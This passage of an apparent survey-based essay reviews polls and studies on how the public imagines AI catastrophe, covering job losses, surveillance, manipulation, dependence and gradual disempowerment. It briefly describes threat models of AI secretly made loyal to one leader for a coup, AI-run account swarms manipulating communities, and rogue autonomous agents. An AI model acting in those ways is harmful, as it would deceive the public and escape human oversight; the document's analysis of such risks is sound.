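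Teslo, a Substack writer, calls this a rejection of "AI gone right". She thinks people sense that they would lose the leverage their labour now gives them, even if they have no name for it. She connects this with gradual disempowerment, a scenario described by experts.

She may well be right about some respondents, but the percentages don't show why people objected. "A world without work" could make people think of leisure, unemployment or boredom, and they might object to any of the three. People can also oppose a world without work without expecting it to happen.

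### Job losses and extinction headlines

Critics of extinction warnings often say that they distract people from the harm AI is doing now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Three groups each read five news headlines, with a short opening text, on a different topic: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

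Participants then rated the outcomes. In the last and largest experiment, with 4,800 Americans in June 2024, they rated how capable AI was of causing each one, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Even people who had just read the extinction headlines rated immediate harms as clearly more likely than existential ones, and thought AI more capable of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi list job losses among the harms people found most pressing, along with bias, misinformation and ethical problems.

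The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, in both experiments that used this measure. Their effect on ratings of immediate harms was small and inconsistent. The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where people who read extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. When corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051), and in the larger third experiment the difference was slightly in the other direction.

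*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts this as evidence that extinction warnings don't distract individuals from present harms, but notes that the warnings could still draw funding, expertise and regulators' attention away from those harms. An experiment on newspaper readers can't show whether the warnings have this wider effect.

Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are much more "concerned" with immediate risks, and a picture caption in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* says that we fear for our jobs more than for our survival. Both claims go a little beyond the ratings. Job losses were only one of several immediate harms compared, and a person can think extinction much less likely than unemployment in the next ten years but still worry a lot about extinction.

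The strangest result is that people rated the impact of existential outcomes about the same as that of immediate harms and of AI's benefits. The scale's upper limit is a more likely explanation than people believing that human extinction would be no more significant than biased software or lost jobs. Someone who gives mass unemployment a 9 can rate human extinction only one point higher.

### Which messages move people

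*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 people in the United States each answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages chosen at random and asked which was the most compelling and which the least, so a typical person saw each message about three times.

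Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, which were also the most consistent. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, and those about existential risk ranked last.

This method only compares messages with each other, so one has to come last even if all 18 would persuade people to sign. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single weak one can lower the theme's average considerably. This happened with mental health, which averaged about zero without a poorly performing message about an AI therapist. Existential risk wasn't equally weak in every age group, and it came fourth out of six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

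Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public. They take the risk of extinction seriously, and hope that concern about everyday harms will build support for policies that also reduce the larger risks. Testing which messages persuade people suits that purpose, but it doesn't show what people picture when they think of an AI catastrophe. A parent may choose the message about children because she thinks a petition could protect them from chatbots, even if she believes that nothing she signs will stop a superintelligence.

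In their focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Elon University found the same attitude, with 60% of adults agreeing that workers must adapt on their own rather than expect outside help. People who see retraining as the answer to AI probably aren't imagining that it will cause society to collapse.

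### Confusion, or a different idea of catastrophe?

When people describe unemployment as an AI catastrophe, a specialist may suspect that they have heard experts warn about extinction or a permanent loss of control and, having seen neither, have substituted the closest harm they know. This probably happens in some polls, because the word "catastrophe" is vague.

People don't seem to confuse losing their jobs with being wiped out when they are asked about both. Hoes and Gilardi found that ratings of existential and immediate risks formed two separate clusters, so a person's answers about one existential outcome predicted their answers about the others better than their views on immediate harms. Respondents also gave the two kinds of risk different odds.

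Alternatively, they may know the difference and think permanent mass unemployment would be catastrophic anyway. That view is defensible. Workers have often won political rights partly because employers and governments needed them, and people whose work nobody needs can't apply pressure by going on strike. If a few owners permanently controlled the economy and everyone else depended on their goodwill, that could count as an existential catastrophe even by the specialists' definition, which covers a permanent loss of power as well as extinction. The idea isn't confined to people who know little about AI. Teslo describes an interview in which Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, said that nearly everyone on Earth would become permanently unemployable and reliant on welfare.

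How much harm mass unemployment would do depends a lot on whether it is permanent. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, but the country kept holding elections and eventually recovered. In Germany, mass unemployment in the same years helped bring Hitler to power. Job losses on that scale can contribute to a political catastrophe but don't make one inevitable, and the outcome depends heavily on how governments respond.

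The British question about recessions comes closest to testing whether people expect a recovery. Half the public chose an option that gave a reason to expect something worse than an ordinary recession, which was that AI would keep improving and take more jobs before people had recovered from the first losses. That is a real argument, but the researchers supplied it, so it is unclear how many people would have thought of it themselves, or how many chose the option just because it was the gloomiest.

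Many people who tell Gallup that AI will reduce the number of jobs, though, may simply expect a serious problem of the kind governments deal with, well or badly, every few decades. It probably assumes too much to say that most respondents have either mistaken unemployment for extinction or redefined catastrophe. Pollsters could find out by asking everyone who predicts mass unemployment whether they think society would recover, and how long that would take.

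## Surveillance, manipulation and the collapse of trusted information

A government could use AI to end political freedom without killing anyone or taking anyone's job. It could watch everybody, change what they want, or leave them unable to find out what is going on. People often mention these dangers together, but they work in different ways.

In the surveillance pathway, a government or company gathers what phones, cameras and computers record. AI searches all of it, which no human workforce could do, and identifies critics. Some of them lose their jobs or go to prison. This deters other people only if they know that someone is watching. Once they do, they keep quiet, and eventually the rulers hardly need to punish anyone.

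Manipulation works better if people don't know it is happening. An AI system learns what persuades different kinds of people, then writes to them, or chats with them for months, until their opinions and votes change. Elections still take place and nobody is afraid, but whoever runs the system chooses the winner.

Trust in information could collapse without anyone planning it. Swindlers, campaigners, foreign governments and bored teenagers all make fake videos and documents for their own reasons. As the fakes get better and more common, people can't tell what is real, so they stop believing genuine evidence too. Courts, newspapers and elections then begin to fail, because they depend on people agreeing on some facts.

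Surveillance helps a manipulator, because a person's private messages show what might persuade them. But a collapse of trust would hinder the manipulator, since a fake video can't persuade someone who no longer believes any video.

### The Clearer Thinking study

Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest when the website Clearer Thinking asked Americans to rate 16 worries about AI. According to Travis M.'s *Study Report*, the team searched the internet for common worries and recruited 403 people in the United States through an online platform in October 2025. Participants saw the worries one at a time, in random order, and rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned").

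Job losses came fourth, followed by concentration of power, autonomous weapons, and handing increasing control to AI. Superintelligence came only 13th, just behind people passing off AI's work as their own. The suffering of AI systems came last, and was the only worry with an average score below 2 ("somewhat concerned"). The top three scored clearly higher than everything except job losses. Further down, many neighbouring scores were too close for the order to mean much.

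The ranking can't show which pathway people fear most, because the item descriptions mix them. "AI misinformation" covered both fake videos and swarms of bots pretending to be human, and its definition already included the resulting damage to public trust and democracy. "Authoritarian control" covered manipulation as well as surveillance. The item on scams covered both a criminal who fakes a relative's voice and a company that sends highly personalised marketing emails. Most people who gave it a high score were probably thinking of the criminal, and phone fraud is harmful but doesn't cause a society to collapse.

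People who worried about one item also tended to worry about the others. A single underlying factor accounted for about half the variation in the answers, so a high score for misinformation partly reflects general unease about AI.

The study also tested whether people worry more when they are told how a harm could happen. Half the participants read a one-sentence definition of each worry. The rest also read a longer description. For authoritarian control, it explained how AI could recognise faces on street cameras, read private messages and work out who disagrees with the government. Across all 16 worries, the longer descriptions raised average concern by only 0.14 points, a difference that chance could explain. People apparently didn't need a detailed explanation to be worried. They may already have had one in mind, or the word "authoritarian" may have been enough.

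### Privacy and misinformation in larger polls

Larger polls show similar worries, but most of their questions are about milder harms than tyranny. Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 US adult citizens about the effects of technology, and 84% were at least somewhat concerned about misinformation, 83% about personal privacy and 76% about government surveillance. The shares were similar among people who had worked in the technology industry, at 86% for misinformation and 71% for surveillance. The questions were about technology in general, so some respondents may have been thinking of smartphones or social media.

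*Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll about AI, which surveyed 1,001 registered voters from 17 to 20 April. In the poll, 63% said AI hurts privacy and 13% said it helps. Privacy had the most negative balance of the six areas covered, well below job creation, which 56% said AI hurts and 21% said it helps.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania got a similar result from a longer list. In its *Artificial Intelligence* survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026, 69% expected AI to harm "personal privacy and data security" over the next ten years and 6% expected it to help. This was the worst balance of 13 areas, although the centre had asked about seven of them a few months earlier. The share expecting harm was almost the same among people who hadn't used AI in the past month (68%) and the heaviest users (69%).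 Opinion was less one-sided on the accuracy of online news and information, where 51% expected harm and 12% expected an improvement.

Loss of privacy is only the first step on the path from surveillance to catastrophe, and "data security" probably makes people think of a stolen card number at least as readily as of a secret police force.

Most Americans also think they can still tell real videos from fake ones. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 adults, 56% were confident they could. Some of them must be overconfident. 28% of those polled said they had shared a video they later discovered was AI-generated, and the figure excludes anyone who did so and never found out.

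### "Tool of tyranny"

None of these polls records how people think losing privacy would lead to losing freedom. Some of the best evidence comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for online privacy. More than 66,800 people around the world answered a Mozilla Foundation survey about AI. The foundation asked them for two words describing how they felt about AI and an explanation of why they felt that way.

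*A Healthy Narrative for Artificial Intelligence*, by the New York research group Harmony Labs, describes the stories found in the explanations. Software grouped answers that shared ideas, emotions and metaphors, and people then read and interpreted the groups. In the story Harmony Labs called "tool of tyranny", AI is a spy that governments and corporations use to mislead people, invade their privacy and limit their freedom. People who tell this story fear AI and are angry with those who use it. They see some chance of defending themselves, but expect to lose jobs, freedoms and their way of life.

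The respondents' own answers are less complete. One wrote, "There goes all our privacy with face scanning, just like the Chinese government." This respondent named a means and a precedent, but no harm beyond the loss of privacy. Another feared what "corrupt governments and corrupt capitalists" would do. A third listed "the loss of privacy manipulation and jobs" without connecting them. Harmony Labs assembled the complete story from many such fragments and gives no figure for how many people told it. People who answer a Mozilla survey also probably care more about privacy than most.

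Fiction may supply some of the missing steps. According to Newslibre's *Mozilla's Report On AI Reveals Interesting Findings*, the survey also asked which film best shows where AI is heading. 10% of respondents chose *I, Robot*, and another 10% wrote in their own answer, most often *1984*. Orwell's story combines constant surveillance, falsified news and rule by fear, although human police carry out most of it.

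Harmony Labs later compared the effects of three media projects with those of a neutral video. Two of the projects made public figures appear to say things they had never said, and both left viewers more convinced that AI would make the world worse. But all three projects moved people away from "tool of tyranny", because viewers became more confident that governments could regulate AI effectively. One of them, a fake apology by the US judge Brett Kavanaugh, significantly increased support for a different story, in which AI has its own agenda and robots make all our decisions. An example of one danger can apparently make people more afraid of another. (Confidence in regulation is a weak test of the tyranny story, though, because a government can regulate AI companies and still spy on its citizens.)

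Some Britons in YouGov's AI-led interviews linked manipulation directly to collapse. The man who predicted the collapse of society also said the manipulation of news and social media was becoming very sophisticated, and concluded, "It will all end in chaos." A London woman said social media already manipulates people into believing political campaigns, and that AI could do this "on steroids".

### When people welcome surveillance

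By contrast, the FrameWorks Institute reported in 2021 that "Big Brother" worries were mostly absent from its two-hour interviews with 25 Americans, which focused on policing, child welfare and health care. This surprised the researchers. Participants tended to think of AI as a way of seeing. They imagined that cameras would spot a crime or an abused child at once and the authorities would step in. One person suggested implanting chips in children at risk so that social workers could see what was happening to them at any time. Privacy worried people more when companies collected their data to make money, as on social media.

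The settings probably explain much of the difference. Asking about child abuse in an interview encourages people to picture an abuser on camera, while asking about "government surveillance" in a poll encourages them to picture themselves. The participants also generally trusted technology to be accurate and blamed any harm on bad actors, so they had little reason to expect innocent people to suffer.

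Later polls also suggest that support for surveillance depends on its purpose. In Quinnipiac's March poll, Americans split 45% to 44% in favour of the military using AI in surveillance "for security purposes". If that result and YouGov's 76% concerned about government surveillance both held for the same population, at least 21% of people would have that concern and still support this military use. Someone can consistently want cameras to catch a murderer and worry about who controls them. Trust also varies a lot between institutions. YouGov found that 58% of Americans trusted the military at least somewhat to use technology responsibly, but only 22% trusted politicians.

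Opinion may also have become more negative since 2021. In August 2025, 26% of Americans told YouGov that AI had had a positive effect on fighting crime, 23% said a negative effect and 26% said no real effect. But a change over time can't be the whole explanation, because Mozilla's respondents were complaining about face scanning before FrameWorks published its interviews.

The small sample could account for some of the gap. Suppose "mostly absent" means at most two of the 25 people raised the fear. If a tenth of Americans would raise it without prompting, a random sample of 25 would include two or fewer such people 54% of the time. If a fifth would, the chance falls to about 10%. The interviews are therefore consistent with a modest minority of Americans thinking of Big Brother when AI comes up, but not with most Americans doing so. In the American version of the AI-led interviews, 21% of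 YouGov's 1,184 participants raised privacy, data or surveillance, though many presumably meant something milder than Big Brother.

### Catastrophe or everyday harm?

Most people who complain about privacy and fake videos seem to be describing a serious harm that they already live with. In the Fox News poll, 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy, but only 30% said it hurts their own lives, so at least 33% said it hurts privacy without saying it makes their own lives worse. When Quinnipiac asked what the government should do about AI-generated images and audio in political ads, the most popular answer was to require disclosure (45%), ahead of a complete ban (38%). People who think a label is enough probably don't expect society to lose its shared sense of what is true.

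Americans also worry more about deepfakes than about extinction. In June 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 63% were very concerned about misleading AI-generated video and audio, and 16% were very concerned about AI ending the human race. At least 47% were therefore very concerned about deepfakes but not very concerned about extinction.

That comparison still doesn't separate everyday harm from catastrophe, because a permanent dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. The Clearer Thinking study's definition of authoritarian control mentioned the suppression of freedoms "on a massive scale", so the high concern score suggests that some people have something this severe in mind. But concern scores also depend on how likely people think a harm is.

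Like the polls on mass unemployment, these polls don't show whether people expect the damage to be permanent. In August 2025, 41% of Americans told YouGov that AI had already had a negative effect on US democracy, but such damage may be reversible, because voters in a damaged democracy can still remove a government.

### How experts think a dictatorship could last

Experts on AI and dictatorship pay at least as much attention to obedience as to surveillance. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, starts from the fact that anyone seizing power has always needed other people's help. If enough soldiers and officials refuse to carry out orders, the attempt fails. AI that could do their jobs would remove this check, especially if its developers had made it loyal to one leader, openly or secretly. Dario Amodei's essay *The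 Adolescence of Technology* (2026) likewise treats surveillance as one of several tools, along with propaganda and autonomous weapons.

East Germany shows why the obedience of security forces matters. The Stasi, its secret police, had about 90,000 full-time staff and even more informers in a country of 16 million, which is probably close to the limit of what a state can do with human watchers. The regime fell anyway. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces held back. Better surveillance might have found the organisers sooner, but security forces that couldn't refuse an order might have massacred the marchers.

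Dictatorships also end when the leader dies, when his allies fall out or when a foreign army wins a war. AI might help a regime survive some of these events, for example by detecting a plot early or carrying out a dead leader's instructions. It would help less against powerful foreign rivals, and a ruler who depended on AI would have to worry about faults, hackers and the engineers who maintained it. Lasting authoritarian rule therefore needs much more than universal surveillance, though the scenario the public imagines often includes nothing more.

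### Persuasion and shared knowledge

Research on persuasion contradicts part of the popular picture of manipulation, in which AI studies each victim to find a personal weak spot. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with language models. Tailoring the conversation to the individual made little difference. The models were more persuasive when they gave many factual claims, but the methods that increased persuasion most also tended to make those claims less accurate. A manipulator might therefore need little private data, in which case privacy laws would offer limited protection. However, the participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, which many voters would never do.

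AI may be able to manipulate people without winning an argument. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2026), by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, describes large numbers of AI-run accounts that join online communities, behave like ordinary members and agree with one another. Real members could believe that a view is popular when hardly anyone holds it, and change their own views to fit in.

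Other researchers think these fears go beyond the evidence. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that AI affected recent elections less than many had predicted. Misleading material was already plentiful before generative AI, and voters are hard to persuade. Producing more of it has little effect if few people see or believe it. This is a good argument against assuming that every new fake does damage, though past elections are weaker evidence about systems that can hold millions of convincing conversations at once.

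Fakes can also do damage when nobody believes them. A politician caught on camera taking a bribe can dismiss the recording as AI-generated, an advantage that legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend". Public suspicion protects people from some fakes but makes this excuse easier to use. A general loss of trust in recordings probably wouldn't be a catastrophe by itself, since societies had no recordings for most of history. But it could make other catastrophes harder to stop if people dismissed real footage of a massacre or a real warning about a new virus as fake.

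## Dependence on AI and the loss of human abilities

In a slower pathway to catastrophe, AI works well and people hand tasks over to it to save time. They practise those tasks less and get worse at them, and their children may never learn them. After a while, people can't tell when the AI has made a mistake, and eventually they can't manage without it. Specialists call this loss of skill, judgement or self-reliance "enfeeblement".

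People imagine that dependence on AI can end in catastrophe in two ways. In one, the AI suddenly stops working, and nobody remembers how to do its job. E. M. Forster imagined this in his 1909 story "The Machine Stops", whose characters live underground and depend on a machine that no one understands well enough to repair. In the other, the AI keeps making the decisions, and people permanently lose control over those decisions because they no longer know enough to object.

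People who worry about dependence may have any of three losses in mind:

- **Individual skill:** a nurse can no longer work out a dose by hand.
- **Human relationships:** a teenager confides in a chatbot and stops calling his friends.
- **Collective control:** citizens can't change what their government and big companies do, however skilled and sociable each of them is.

### What Americans told Pew in their own words

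Loss of ability is the most common reason Americans give for thinking AI is risky. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, describe a Pew survey of 5,023 US adults from 9 to 15 June 2025. In it, 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. Pew then asked the people in one half of the sample who had said this, "What is the main reason you rate the risks" that way? It sorted the 1,515 people's answers into codes, and an answer could get more than one. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) lists them all, and these are the main ones:

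| Reason for rating the risks as high | Share |
|---|---|
| **Erodes human abilities and connections** | **27%** |
| Makes people too dependent, lazy or less inclined to think | 22% |
| Harms education, art or artists | 4% |
| Makes people less human in general | 3% |
| Loss of social connection | 2% |
| Hurts creativity | 1% |
| **Makes information less accurate** | **18%** |
| **Human control of AI** | **17%** |
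| AI taking over | 9% |
| No control over AI | 8% |
| **Bad uses, such as scams and hacking** | **11%** |
| **Job loss** | **9%** |
| **No answer** | **16%** |

Pew's label for the top category, "abilities and connections", gives connections more prominence than they had in the answers. Most of the 27% were worried about dependence, laziness or thinking less, and only 2% mentioned losing touch with other people. The 27% is a share of the people who rated the risks as high, equal to about 15% of all adults.

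Pew asked 421 people in the other half of the sample why they rated AI's *benefits* as low, and 32% also mentioned the erosion of abilities or connections.

The published answers describe weaker people but no catastrophe. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* quotes a woman in her thirties who thought that overcoming obstacles was "essential to forming our character" and that many people would take the easy way out. A teacher in her forties feared that children would let AI do the hard parts of learning and never develop curiosity or critical thinking. Neither woman said what would happen to a society of such people. A man in his sixties came closer to describing a loss of collective control, and Pew quotes him under that heading. He thought AI would advance too fast for society to regulate it, which could happen without anyone becoming less capable.

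Pew's closed questions in the same survey produced much higher numbers. Half of adults said AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 53% said the same about thinking creatively. Project Liberty Institute's *People Aren’t Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* (2025) reports a later survey, by the polling company SSRS, in which majorities also took a negative view of AI's effect on both. Many people therefore agree that AI will damage relationships when a pollster raises the subject, but few give it as their main reason for worrying. Similarly, most Americans expect AI to cause job losses, but only 9% of Pew's group mentioned them.

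Worry about dependence has probably grown since chatbots became popular. In November 2021, Pew Research Center asked people who were more concerned than excited about AI to explain why. According to its report *How Americans think about artificial intelligence*, 19% mentioned job losses, 12% the loss of human connections and qualities, and only 7% overreliance. The rise from 7% to 22% isn't an exact measure of change, because the two surveys asked different questions of different groups.

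Pew Research Center doesn't appear to have repeated its open-ended question about risks in 2026, but in February it asked chatbot users how the tools affected them personally. Among all adults, 21% said chatbots helped their creativity and 11% said chatbots hurt it. Since only 49% of adults use chatbots, those figures equal about 43% and 22% of users. About seven in ten users saw no effect on their relationships. Many people seem to expect AI to weaken other people rather than themselves. They could be right, since a lonely teenager may be at more risk than the average user, but people are also bad at noticing their own decline.

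### Elon University's public and expert surveys

Elon University's researchers have asked about a longer list of human capacities. In July 2025, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) asked 1,005 US adults how AI was likely to change each one over the next decade. These are nine of the 12:

| Capacity | More negative change | More positive change |
|---|---|---|
| Social and emotional intelligence | 55% | 9% |
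| Willingness and capacity to think deeply | 53% | 14% |
| Thinking about one's own thinking | 53% | 10% |
| Ability to act independently | 49% | 11% |
| Decision-making and problem-solving | 48% | 16% |
| Innovative thinking and creativity | 45% | 17% |
| Confidence in one's own abilities | 43% | 17% |
| Mental well-being | 42% | 12% |
| Curiosity and capacity to learn | 38% | 24% |

A social ability ranks worst here, unlike in Pew's open answers. All 12 capacities belong to individuals, so even "ability to act independently" describes what a person can do and is little evidence of whether the public can still steer a government.

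The centre put the same questions to technology experts about six months before the public survey, and more than 300 replied. They expected mostly negative change in nine of the 12 areas but were more hopeful about curiosity, decision-making and creativity, according to Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human* (2025). Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Public fears about the impact of AI systems* (2025) reports that the public expected more harm than good in all 12. The comparison is loose because the public sample represents US adults, while the experts' answers can't be generalised beyond those who replied.

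The same limit applies to a second group of experts, canvassed between December 2025 and February 2026 for *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026). Of the more than 4,000 people invited, 386 responded, including academics, business people and commentators. They were most worried about the loss of human agency. Their essays describe AI choosing what people read, predicting what they will do, and deciding who gets a job or a loan, while people find its decisions increasingly hard to question. More than half (56%) expected AI to eventually influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions.

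One of them, Roger Spitz, made the link to catastrophe that Pew's respondents left out. He wrote that the existential danger may come from people relying on systems they don't understand, a condition he calls "superstupidity". (Of the 197 essay writers who answered a question about their own use of AI, 26% said a language model had helped them write.)

### What Anthropic's users said

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has collected far more answers than Pew or Elon University. In December 2025 it invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview conducted by Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. The interview covered what they wanted from AI, and then how AI might develop in ways that went against their hopes or values. Each person could raise several concerns, and Claude sorted the answers.

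Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports categories that roughly match the three kinds of loss. "Cognitive atrophy", which covers lost skills and declining critical thinking, came up in 16.3% of interviews. "Wellbeing and dependency", which includes loneliness and preferring AI companions to people, came up in 11.2%. "Autonomy and agency" was the most common of the three at 21.9%, but it covers both people becoming passive and AI making decisions without oversight. Existential risk came up in only 6.7% of interviews.

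In a separate count, 17% of people discussed cognitive atrophy as a harm, and nearly half of them had seen it in themselves or others. One heavy user in the United States said, "I don't think as much as I used to." Teachers reported seeing it most often (24%, compared with 4% of tradespeople), presumably in their pupils. Anthropic suggests that AI may help people who choose to learn something and do more damage where students use it as a shortcut.

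People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. A South Korean user described confiding in Claude when a friendship became strained, and said this was how the friendship ended.

These percentages describe Claude users, not the public. People who dislike AI rarely have a Claude account, and people badly harmed by dependence on AI may have stopped using it. Some users may also have softened their criticism because they were talking to the company's own product. The interviews began with people's hopes, which may have encouraged them to name concerns that mirrored those hopes. But regular users can report how AI has affected them, while many respondents in a national poll can only guess.

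Anthropic's second study included people who don't use AI. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 and showed them 20 possible harms. Of those surveyed, 64% were worried about job losses and 56% about cognitive dependency, in which AI leaves people unable to think for themselves (Anthropic, 2026). The figures include anyone who chose one of the top four points on a five-point scale, so they reflect a good deal of mild concern.

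YouGov also asked people how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. About a fifth of those worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried. As shares of the whole sample, that is roughly 11% and 15%, so most people who rely heavily on AI aren't worried about relying on it.

Anthropic concludes that the fear is mostly about the future. That conclusion suits a company that sells AI, and a question about disruption can't really support it, because disruption isn't the same as lost skill. A taxi driver whose car breaks down can still drive despite the disruption, while a student who has forgotten how to plan an essay may not notice until the exam.

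### Does using AI make people less skilled?

A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* provides some direct evidence for the first step of the pathway. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

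Experiments have found that people can learn less when they use AI. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave some Turkish secondary school students an ordinary chatbot for maths practice. These students did 48% better than others while they had the chatbot, then 17% worse in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented the drop in exam performance. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz soon afterwards, compared with 67% for the rest. Participants who asked the AI for explanations tended to do better than those who just had it write the code.

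AI can also help people learn. In a 2025 Harvard experiment by Kestin and colleagues, physics students learned more in less time from a specially designed AI tutor than from a well-taught class. AI seems to reduce skill when it does the part of the work that a person would have learned from.

These studies are small or short, and none shows a whole society losing an ability it needs. Many skills can also be lost without harm. Few people can navigate by the stars, for example, but ships still reach their destinations. Losing a skill is dangerous when a person has to catch the machine's mistakes or take over from it. In 2009 the autopilot of an Air France jet disconnected over the Atlantic, the crew mishandled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Four years later the US aviation regulator urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often. A profession can therefore notice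 the problem and respond, though a plane crash makes the problem easier to notice.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025), the best-known expert account of a slow loss of control, does not depend on people losing skills. It starts with two reasons why states, companies and cultures serve people, to the extent that they do. One is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, buying things, or choosing what to read and believe. The other is that these institutions don't work without people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas.

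AI could gradually remove companies' and governments' need for people. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI gains an advantage, so its competitors do the same. As wages shrink, the government raises more of its money from firms that run on AI and less from workers. It can also automate its offices, its police and eventually its army. The government then has less reason to look after its citizens, because they can no longer threaten to stop work or refuse orders. Meanwhile, AI produces more of what people read and watch, and provides more of their companionship.

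These changes reinforce one another. Rich automated firms can lobby for laws that suit them, AI-made culture can make the new arrangement seem normal, and a country that holds back on adopting AI may fall behind its rivals. Eventually, people can't influence the institutions around them and may not even be able to get what they need to live. This can happen without any AI system rebelling, even if each does exactly what its operator asks. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of influence could be permanent, which would make it an existential catastrophe.

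Oil is a partial precedent. Governments funded by oil instead of taxes are often less responsive to their citizens, though political scientists disagree about how strong the effect is. Norway has stayed democratic, but its democratic institutions were already firmly established when it found oil.

The main objection to the idea that people would gradually lose power is that AI systems that do what people ask would help them keep it. Shareholders would still own the companies, and voters would still choose the government. Each of them could have a brilliant AI adviser to warn them of the danger and explain how to avoid it.

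Defenders of the argument reply that people can understand a problem and still be unable to stop it. An adviser can tell a chief executive that everyone would be better off if all companies slowed down, but a company that slows down alone still loses business. Shares and votes also count only while courts, police and officials enforce them, and those institutions too would depend less on people.

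That reply shows why good advice might not be enough, but it doesn't make the outcome inevitable. People would have most of their influence in the early stages and could use it then, for instance to give every citizen a stake in AI companies. Governments have sometimes acted together to restrain their own industries, as when they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The scenario depends heavily on whether governments would act together again while voters could still force them to.

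### Weaker people or indifferent institutions

In most of the public's answers, the harm is that people become lazy, lonely or unable to think. Kulveit and colleagues attribute the harm to institutions' incentives. If schools somehow kept everyone as skilled as they are today, that would satisfy the teacher who wrote to Pew, but it would make little difference to the expert scenario, because a company would still replace a skilled accountant with AI that did the same work for less.

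Britain's hand-loom weavers were in this position in the early nineteenth century. They could weave as well as ever, but power looms made cloth more cheaply, and the weavers' wages collapsed. They petitioned Parliament for a minimum wage and didn't get one. Most of them couldn't vote. Modern workers can, but according to the gradual disempowerment argument, their votes would also lose much of their force once governments stopped needing them.

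The two accounts can still overlap, because people who have stopped thinking for themselves are less likely to notice that they are losing influence or to organise against it. Many of the essays that Anderson and Rainie collected include elements of both, describing automated systems that people can't challenge as well as people who don't try to challenge them.

Few surveys come close to asking about institutions' incentives. The Clearer Thinking study asked about handing increasing control to AI, but a respondent could fear that for other reasons, such as AI making mistakes. Pew found that 60% of Americans want AI to have no role in decisions about how to govern the country. A government could respect that wish by leaving every decision to humans and still have less and less reason to care what the public thought.

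## People misusing AI or AI acting on its own

Most of the catastrophes people imagine could start either with someone misusing AI or with an AI system that nobody controls. When pollsters make Americans choose between the two, more choose misuse. In a national Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September 2026, 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they were more concerned about autonomous AI agents (systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions). Another 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12% gave no opinion. The poll followed a run of warnings about rogue AI agents, which could easily have led more people to choose agents.

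In the same poll, 73% of adults were concerned about a threat to human survival, but only 33% chose autonomous agents as the greater danger. At least 40% of adults therefore had that concern without choosing autonomous agents. Some of them may expect people to use AI to wipe out humanity. Others may fear both causes and have picked the one that worried them slightly more.

### What a forced choice measures

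Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, concluded from the poll that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm. The question can't show that, because it measures how many people are more worried about each threat, but not how much more worried they are or how worried they are overall.

The invented numbers below produce the same 52–33 split. Each person scores both dangers from 0 to 10, and anyone who scores a danger 6 or higher counts as worried about it.

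| Invented group | People | Score for misuse | Score for AI acting alone | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very worried, slightly more about misuse | 40 | 9 | 8 | Misuse |
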